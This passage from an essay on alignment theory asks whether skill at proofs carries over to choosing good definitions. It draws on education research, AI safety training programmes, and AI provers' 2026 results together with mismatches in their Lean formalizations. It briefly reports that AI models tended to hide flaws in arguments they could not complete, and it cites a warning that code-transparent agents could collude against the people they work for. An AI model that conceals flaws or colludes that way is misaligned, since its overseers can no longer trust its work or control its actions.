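The researchers then tried simpler and simpler problems. 63% of students wrote a correct equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this University". Only 27% did so for a problem in which five people at a restaurant order strudel for every four who order cheesecake. Yet the same students answered more than 95% of a set of ordinary algebra questions correctly. One student with a B+ in calculus, who could differentiate quickly using the chain rule, couldn't solve any of four such translation problems.

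More than four-fifths of the wrong answers had the form 6*S* = *P*, where *S* is the number of students and *P* the number of professors. The correct equation is *S* = 6*P*. With 10 professors and 60 students, the wrong equation gives 360 = 10. Some students had translated the sentence word by word. Others had pictured six students on one side of a desk and a professor on the other, then written an equation to match the picture.

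In a further experiment, 17 engineers with 10 to 30 years of experience wrote an equation for a similar sentence about sandwiches and hamburgers, and nine got it right. The next day, with no discussion of the first problem, all 17 correctly wrote a short computer program that calculated the number of people drinking beer at a party from the number drinking spirits.

This gives some support to Barnett's advice to write informal models as mathematics or code, and suggests that code may sometimes be better. A program has to turn an input into an output, so its author is less likely to treat the letters as labels for people. But only the programming question told the engineers which number to calculate from which. No group did the tasks in the opposite order, so some of the improvement may also have come from practice.

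These results show that people can be good at manipulating symbols but bad at choosing what to write. They don't show that mathematical maturity is unhelpful, because solving 5*x* = 50 takes very little of it. The students also had much less to decide than an alignment theorist does, since they were asked to write an equation with two letters in it.

Regular mistakes are easier to correct through teaching than random ones. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton gave 1,325 schoolchildren a test of 15 subtractions. Some children write 143 − 28 = 125 because they always take the smaller digit from the larger. Another 107 children missed all six problems that required borrowing from a zero. Such a child could score 60% and seem to have half learned subtraction, though one faulty step explained every error. A teacher who saw only the score would probably repeat the whole lesson.

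Mistakes in formalization may follow regular patterns too. Two plausible examples are the mistakes Shimi describes, rushing to a formula and then judging it by its elegance. But he identified them by looking back on his own work, and nobody has counted how often other people make them.

### Whether the gains carry over

Barnett's suggestion that studying mathematics helps people learn to formalize is a claim about "transfer", the psychologists' term for the effect of learning one thing on performance at another. *Rethinking transfer* describes an older claim of this kind, the doctrine of "formal discipline", which was popular at the start of the twentieth century and held that practice has general effects on the mind. Edward Thorndike and his colleagues were among the first to challenge it by testing people on tasks they had not practised.

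Many later studies of transfer were disappointing. In the 1980s, for example, people hoped that learning the programming language LOGO would make children better at thinking and problem solving elsewhere. In many studies, children who learned it did no better than other children on tests of transfer. Schwartz quotes the psychologist Douglas Detterman as saying that "most studies fail to find transfer" and that claims to have found it rest on very generous criteria.

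Practice can even make people worse at a new task. Abraham and Edith Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 litres, one can get 100 litres by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 litres once and 3 litres twice. After several problems like this, many people used the same long method to get 20 litres from jars of 23, 49 and 3 litres, though they could have filled the 23-litre jar and poured off 3 litres. Someone who has spent years proving theorems about MDPs may likewise use an MDP when a different mathematical object would suit the idea better.

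Other results are more encouraging. Geiger (1995) reviewed research on applied problem solving, including Schoenfeld's, and found good reason to think that people can learn this skill and that it helps them with everyday problems, though only as a long-term objective. In 2019, researchers reported that a training programme called reflective problem-solving had improved students' work beyond the subject matter they trained on.

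The results also depend on the test. Leighton, Rogers and Maguire (1999), in *Assessment of Student Problem-Solving on Ill-Defined Tasks*, note that researchers have traditionally measured problem solving mainly with formal, objectively scored tests, such as multiple-choice exams. They expected these tests to predict how people handle everyday problems. But choosing a formalism is an ill-defined task, and a course could raise exam scores without affecting how well students choose one.

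Schwartz objects that the usual tests of transfer measure only how efficiently people repeat an old behaviour in a new situation, and that people take them without outside help. Mathematical training might show no benefit on such a test and still be useful if it helped someone learn an unfamiliar formalism quickly. Turner, for instance, could start without the right definition of power as long as he could learn from the small MDPs he worked through.

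### What alignment programmes have tried

Dovetail, an agent foundations research group that Altair leads, ran its first fellowship from late 2024. Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four of them and accepted three, and a fourth fellow came from an earlier project. Altair rejected some applicants because their mathematics was too weak, and others because it was too advanced for Altair to help them. The fellows did about 1,000 hours of work over about three months, at $25 an hour.

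The fellows wrote four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two posts presenting original ideas they had not yet formalized. Altair estimates that it takes about three months to get people up to speed, which was the fellowship's original length. Most of an earlier three-month project was also spent on background. Altair thought the fellowship had gone well enough to extend it by four months, and that research results were much more likely by the end of the extension.

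The fellows produced too few results in the first three months to judge the training. This could mean that formalization is hard to teach or that three months is too short. Nobody tested the fellows beforehand, and there was no comparison group.

For the next round, Dovetail looked for "mathematical maturity" beyond what people learn in a science or mathematics degree, according to *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025). It described most of its ideas as "pre-mathematical" and said the work would start with translating them into suitable formalisms, which is a different skill from the one it selected for. Some suggested projects, such as extending a published theorem from one time step to several, rely mainly on proofs. Another was to formalize the "fragility of value", the idea that an AI's goal could lead to disaster if it left out even one of the things people care about. Applicants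 who passed the early interviews received £200 to spend 6 to 10 hours developing a proposal, which probably revealed something about their judgement as well as their mathematics.

The Iliad Intensive is a larger and more structured course. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* explains that the April 2026 course in London took 16 of 40 applicants and taught 20 modules in four weeks, one a day. Students attended lectures, read papers, held discussions, wrote code and did mathematical exercises. Iliad selected them mainly for mathematical expertise, but the organizers told one reader that calculus, probability and some self-taught linear algebra and real analysis would probably have been enough.

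Iliad's course materials, published in May 2026, list general mathematical maturity as a useful prerequisite, so the course assumes students already have some. The module summaries describe plenty of exercises in proving results, but none in which students propose their own definition of an informal idea.

Some modules come close. One starts with the question of which training examples cause which behaviours in a model. It restates this as how the model would change if some examples counted for more or less, then develops three frameworks for answering that and shows how they are related. Students can see one question lead to several formalisms, though they don't choose the formalisms themselves. Another module covers the assumptions that let a utility function represent an agent's preferences, and what happens without some of them.

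One passage in the materials claims that an agent which reliably avoids being tricked into wasteful trades must behave as if it had a utility function. A reader thought this was wrong and linked to an earlier argument against it. Another reader agreed with the objection, but thought that people accept utility functions for a different reason, which is that many real tasks, such as making a profit, come with a complete ranking of outcomes. Settling this disagreement would be good practice for students in choosing a formalism.

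Most participants in the April course liked it and would recommend it, though some found the teaching uneven or questioned the choice of topics. This feedback measures satisfaction rather than skill. Iliad's three-month research fellowship, listed in *Announcing* (2026), was due to end on 4 December 2026, so any effect on the fellows' later research has yet to appear.

### Training and selection

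Even excellent research by former participants would not show that these programmes work. Iliad chose people for its autumn programmes by "estimated mathematical strength", and such people would probably have done better than average without a course.

Suppose a programme scores 40 applicants on a 100-point scale and admits the best 16. The admitted applicants average 75, and the rejected applicants average 55. A year later, the two groups average 77 and 56. Of the 21-point gap between them, 20 points existed before the course, so the participants gained only one point more than the rejected applicants.

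A lottery would avoid this problem. If 32 applicants qualified for 16 places, the programme could draw the 16 at random and later test all 32. With only 16 people in each group, the effect would have to be about one standard deviation for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect that large would lift an average person above 84% of the comparison group, and most courses can't be expected to do that much. But Iliad scheduled four Intensives between August and November 2026. Four lotteries of the same size would put 64 people in each group, enough to give the same chance of detecting an effect half as large.

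A lottery sometimes turns away a stronger applicant in favour of a weaker one. The LessWrong user self embedded agent, announcing three more Iliad fellowship cohorts, argued that very powerful AI may arrive soon and that the field should bring people in as soon as possible. Someone who holds this view may not want to use places for an experiment. But a programme that is expanding quickly also has more to lose if its training doesn't work.

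### Practices that people recommend

*How to become an AI safety researcher* recommends finding an experienced mentor and trying to absorb how they think. This is the usual way to learn research in most fields, but its effect is hard to test because good mentors attract good students. Turner advises people who are stuck to find the smallest thing that still confuses them and work out what is happening there. Barnett warns against mathematical "rabbit holes", where difficult calculations feel like progress but don't help with the original question.

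In Schoenfeld's experiment, untrained students saw four examples of each strategy and mostly failed to notice what the examples had in common. Naming the common feature helped a great deal. People who follow the advice to collect many examples of good and bad definitions may therefore learn more if someone explains why each one works or fails. No one has tested whether it also helps to choose examples that are as unlike one another as possible, as Wentworth does with applications.

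Altair encourages fellows to write explainers, because people who try to explain a paper quickly find out which parts they haven't understood. Writing explainers seems likely to improve understanding of existing formalisms, but it starts from someone else's definitions. A commenter on Barnett's guide suggested economic modelling, which requires the learner to make more choices, although an economics course can also consist mostly of ready-made models.

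The exercises that other commenters wished for would be fairly easy to write. An exercise could give students an informal idea and a few clear cases, ask for a definition, and only then reveal a harder case. Suppose the idea is a shareholder's power in a vote. In the clear cases, every shareholder has the same number of votes, or one has all of them. A student might then define power as a person's share of the votes.

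The harder case is a company where Ann has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Cat has 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass. Ben has 49 times as many votes as Cat, but they have equal power, because either of them can pass a motion with Ann and they can't pass one without her. A better definition of power counts how often a person's vote decides the result. For each person, the other two can vote in four ways. Ann's vote decides the result in three of them, and Ben's and Cat's votes in one each. Students would then have to defend this definition against new cases, such as shareholders who always vote together.

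### A trial of both kinds of training

The experiment that would compare the two skills could also measure the effects of training. Researchers could randomly assign about 200 applicants with a wide range of mathematical backgrounds to three groups of similar size. One group would take a course in proofs, another would spend the same number of hours on formalization exercises, and the third would go on a waiting list and take a course later.

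Everyone would take the two tests from that experiment, one in proving and one in defining, before the courses, soon afterwards and six months later. The judges of the definitions should not know who took which course. The ideas to define should come from subjects that neither course covered, or the test would mostly measure memory. Nobody should get a list of strategies or a reminder to use one, because Schoenfeld's students relied on both.

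If the proof course improved people's definitions as much as the formalization course did, the best advice to a future alignment theorist would be to study more mathematics. If each course improved only the skill it taught, programmes that select and teach mainly for mathematics would need to add exercises in choosing definitions. If the proof course helped only people who began with little mathematics, the results would show roughly how much mathematical maturity a person needs before more of it stops helping with formalization.

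Both courses might also fail to improve anyone's definitions. This would not prove that the ability to choose a formalism is inborn, because a few weeks may be too short and people may learn it only by working on one problem for years. To test that, researchers would have to follow the participants for much longer and see whose definitions other people came to use.

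## What automated theorem proving shows about the two skills

A trial that trained people in proving and defining would take years. AI systems have started to prove major theorems, so they offer another way to study the two skills. If the skills go together, an extremely strong prover should also be good at writing definitions.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released proofs from an unreleased model that settled 372 groups of open problems. These included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to a ranking cited in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends Bernhard Riemann's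 1859 conjecture. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

OpenAI's results show that AI systems can be extremely good at proofs. But people had already stated the problems that OpenAI gave its model, so the model did not have to turn a vague idea into a problem.

Some leading mathematicians worry about this imbalance. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Twenty-eight Fields medallists then published an open letter warning that using open problems to test AI models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems,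 researchers ask* describes an October lecture in which Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

### New constructions inside old problems

In February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he had seen no genuinely new idea from a language model. Three months later, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the model used methods that had been standard in number theory for decades but that experts had thought far-fetched to apply to plane geometry. Someone who counts only new concepts as new ideas could still agree with Hairer.

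The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to dismiss. Subhash Khot's conjecture is about systems of equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b*, in which numbers wrap around after *p* values, like the hours on a clock. With *p* = 5, the equations

*x* − *y* = 1, *y* − *z* = 2 and *x* − *z* = 4

cannot all hold, because the first two give *x* − *z* = 3. Any two of them can. It is easy to tell whether all the equations in a system can hold, since choosing a value for one variable fixes every variable connected to it. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if only 99% of the equations can hold. For large enough *p*, even finding values that satisfy 1% of them is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. (Random guesses satisfy one equation in *p* on average, so *p* has to be at least 100.)

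To prove this, one translates a problem known to be NP-hard into equations of this kind. The translation uses a code, which stores a possible solution with enough repetition that equations between pairs of entries can test it. Earlier attempts used the Hadamard code, which turns 3 bits into 8, and the long code, which turns 3 bits into 256, but neither produced a proof.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reaction to the AI's proof, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". About three weeks later, after studying the proof with Khot and others, she described the code in a talk abstract as "Hadamard with a noise test" (in Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). The new code had turned out to be related to a familiar one, but she still considered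 the new code the proof's innovation.

If a new construction counts as a new idea, Hairer's remark no longer holds. The model even wrote a definition, because it had to define the code before using it. But the conjecture provided a test for that definition. Any code that made the translation work would do, and a proof could confirm that it worked.

Khot had no such test when he chose what to conjecture. He had to judge that these equations, with this gap between 99% and 1%, were worth studying. Evidence that they were came later, when researchers showed that the conjecture, if true, would settle how well computers can approximate the answers to many optimization problems.

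Turner's search for a definition of power was more like Khot's task than the model's. If he had asked an AI system for any definition that made "most agents seek power" a theorem, the system could have satisfied the request by defining power as whatever most agents seek.

In another recent case, people and AI divided the work between them. The informal question was whether quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson, who helped to formalize it, describes how it became a problem about polynomials:

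1. In 1998, Beals and colleagues showed that if a quantum algorithm looks up *T* bits of data, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2*T*.
2. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that whenever such a polynomial varies enough, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it.
3. They proved that an ordinary computer could then imitate the quantum algorithm on most data without many more lookups. It would look up an influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the polynomial was almost constant.
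4. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the conjecture, which it had obtained with an internal Claude model. For a polynomial of degree *d*, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶.

The second step needs the words "varies enough" to exclude functions that are nearly constant. For example, the average of 100 bits is a polynomial of degree 1, and no single bit can change it by more than 0.01. But its variance is only 0.0025, so the conjecture does not apply. Aaronson and Ambainis had to find a condition that excluded such cases and still left the conjecture strong enough to answer the original question. They did this 17 years before the proof, and some of the people who later worked on the conjecture had little interest in quantum computing.

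### What a proof checker cannot check

A Lean formalization has definitions, a statement and a proof. The checker confirms that the statement follows from the definitions, but it cannot check whether either matches what the author had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that Lean might therefore verify a different theorem from the intended one.

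Suppose someone defines an agent's shutdown time as the smallest number *n* such that the agent is off after *n* steps. If the agent never switches off, there is no such number. But the standard operation in Lean's main library for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers gives 0 for an empty set, by convention. Under a definition that uses this operation, an agent that never switches off would have a shutdown time of 0, and Lean would accept a proof that its shutdown time is less than five steps.

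Real mismatches occur, though those found in OpenAI's releases are milder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it and notes that in many cases nobody has done so systematically. According to a passage from the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

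In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the paper OpenAI published with it. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI answered that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

These problems are manageable when everyone agrees on the definitions. Nobody can read 17.4 million lines of Lean, but a person can learn what the Riemann proof establishes by reading only the statement and the definitions it uses. Mathematicians settled those definitions long ago. Two organizations that support Lean certified both the statement and the proof within a day of the announcement, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* (2026).

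Formalizing a claim is harder when a word in it has several reasonable meanings. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objected to the meaning of "exists". The proof uses a compactness argument, which shows that some of the approximations in a series must approach a limit but may show little about that limit. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, for example, the limit is 0 or 1 depending on which terms one selects. The official description of the prize problem accepts existence in this weak sense only if one also proves certain properties of the limit. Lean can check a proof of either kind of existence, but people have to decide which kind they want.

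Most of the important words in alignment are still like "exists". The first version of Nayebi's paper on ranked utilities defined "off" so loosely that every off-switch counted as working. Lean would have accepted a correct proof that the agent kept its switch working in this sense. It would have rejected any proof of the false theorem about prover-estimator debate, and the faulty proof about natural latents. In the cases from the previous sections, a proof checker would have caught the mathematical errors but not the flawed modeling choices, which needed repair most often.

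An AI prover can still help someone who already suspects that a definition is wrong. They could ask it to prove that a switch with a cut wire does not work. Under Nayebi's first definition, the prover would instead prove that the switch works, which would expose the mistake. Anyone can test a definition this way by listing cases where the right answer is clear and asking for a proof that the definition handles each one correctly. But the test covers only the cases a person thinks to list, which may not include a cut wire.

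Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the same failure in an imagined AI tool for proving inequalities. The tool produces a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Levine attributes this to a gap in how the designers defined the tool's task, so better training in proofs would not fix it.

### Questions for an AI prover

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an essay written shortly after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, forecast much of this. It predicted that AI models would write near-superhuman proofs in Lean within months, and that the bottleneck in theoretical alignment would then shift from solving problems to skill at posing questions. The essay urged researchers to agree on formal definitions and each prepare 100 to 1,000 questions, so that they would not waste the first weeks deciding what to ask. It also insisted on formal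 proofs, because AI models tended to hide flaws in arguments they could not complete.

The forecast was too early but right about the direction. A commenter had thought the period the essay described could last several years rather than two or three months.

The author then tried to start a bank of questions, but Lean users had not yet formalized most of the objects needed to write them, such as Nash equilibria and computational complexity. The author, an undergraduate, began formalizing these objects, but the project soon became too big for one person.

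This task is different from choosing a formalism. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Game theorists agreed on this definition decades ago, so putting it into Lean only requires careful translation. Power and corrigibility have no agreed definitions to translate. Aaronson, who teaches a course on alignment theory, says that the field has "no accepted body of mathematical theory". The essay treated definitions mainly as something to write down in advance, which underestimates the work of choosing them.

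Levine's paper introduces mathematicians to open problems from a collection called MAIS, organized by field so that people with no background in AI safety can start on them now. One problem comes from a game in which two programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

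Two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if *F* is provable, then *F* is true", it can also prove *F*. Let *F* be "both copies cooperate". If a proof of *F* exists, each copy will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes *F* true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *F*.

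A practical FairBot can search only proofs up to some length *k*. Two copies still cooperate once *k* is large enough, but how large it must be is an open problem. An AI prover could start on this today. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have already built an automated system that writes such proofs in Lean for pairs of programs. But a solution would not show that real AI agents will be able to read each other's code, or that their cooperation would be good for people. Levine warns that agents this transparent to each other could also collude against the people they work for.

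Elsewhere, Levine leaves the choice of formalism open. An agent's goal can be modeled as a utility function or, in a view from neuroscience, as a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. An animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C would find the cold surprising and look for shelter. If *g* is this distribution, then log *g* works as a utility function, so the two views partly agree. But the neuroscientific model also makes the agent value information for its own sake, while a utility maximizer values it only for its uses. A prover can derive such relations between the views, but the choice between them depends on which real systems one wants to describe.

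### Whether cheap proofs lead to better definitions

Alignment researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much AI provers would help them. Some think the bottleneck comes before formalization. They argue that nobody has a systematic way to turn a philosophical or scientific problem into a mathematical one, and that hardly any well-defined mathematical problem has a solution that would help much with the risks of advanced AI.

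Others reply that automating proofs makes it easier to find good definitions, because researchers can quickly discover what a definition implies and then revise it. They expect this to help most in areas already close to a suitable formalism, such as breaking a neural network down into circuits, and less where the concepts are still obscure, such as whether people's moral views would converge.

The alignment cases suggest that automated provers would help, but more with some problems than others. Wentworth's definition of redundant information failed for every finite system, and Soares found the problem only through a long discussion. A prover that could test the definition on a thousand coin tosses might have found it in an afternoon. Turner spent about a year trying to extend his theorems beyond special cases, the kind of work that AI now does well. But AI would not have revealed that the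 reward in his model differed from reward in training unless he had asked about training.

Faster proofs could also make one of Shimi's traps worse. A researcher who rushes to a formula can now get a hundred theorems about it in a week, and may take them as a sign that the formula is right. But theorems are evidence for a formula only if some of the results could have counted against it.

### Testing AI systems on definitions

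One proposed sign that AI systems prove well but form concepts poorly is that people later introduce new concepts to solve problems the systems tried and failed to solve. OpenAI's model left more than 3,000 of its 4,000 problems unsolved, so there may be many candidates. By early October, OpenAI had not said which problems these were, so outsiders could not look for the pattern.

Researchers could also give AI systems the experiment proposed for comparing how well people define and prove. It would have to use unpublished papers, because a model that has read Turner's work can repeat his definition of power without any judgement about definitions.

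If the systems did much worse at defining than at proving, this would show that even extraordinary skill at proofs does not guarantee good definitions. It would be weaker evidence about people, because the difference could come from how companies train the systems. Proofs are well suited to reinforcement learning because a proof checker can mark millions of attempts automatically, but nobody has an equally reliable way to mark definitions. Mathematics students spend years working on both proofs and examples, which may teach them something about definitions that a system rewarded only for finished proofs does not learn.
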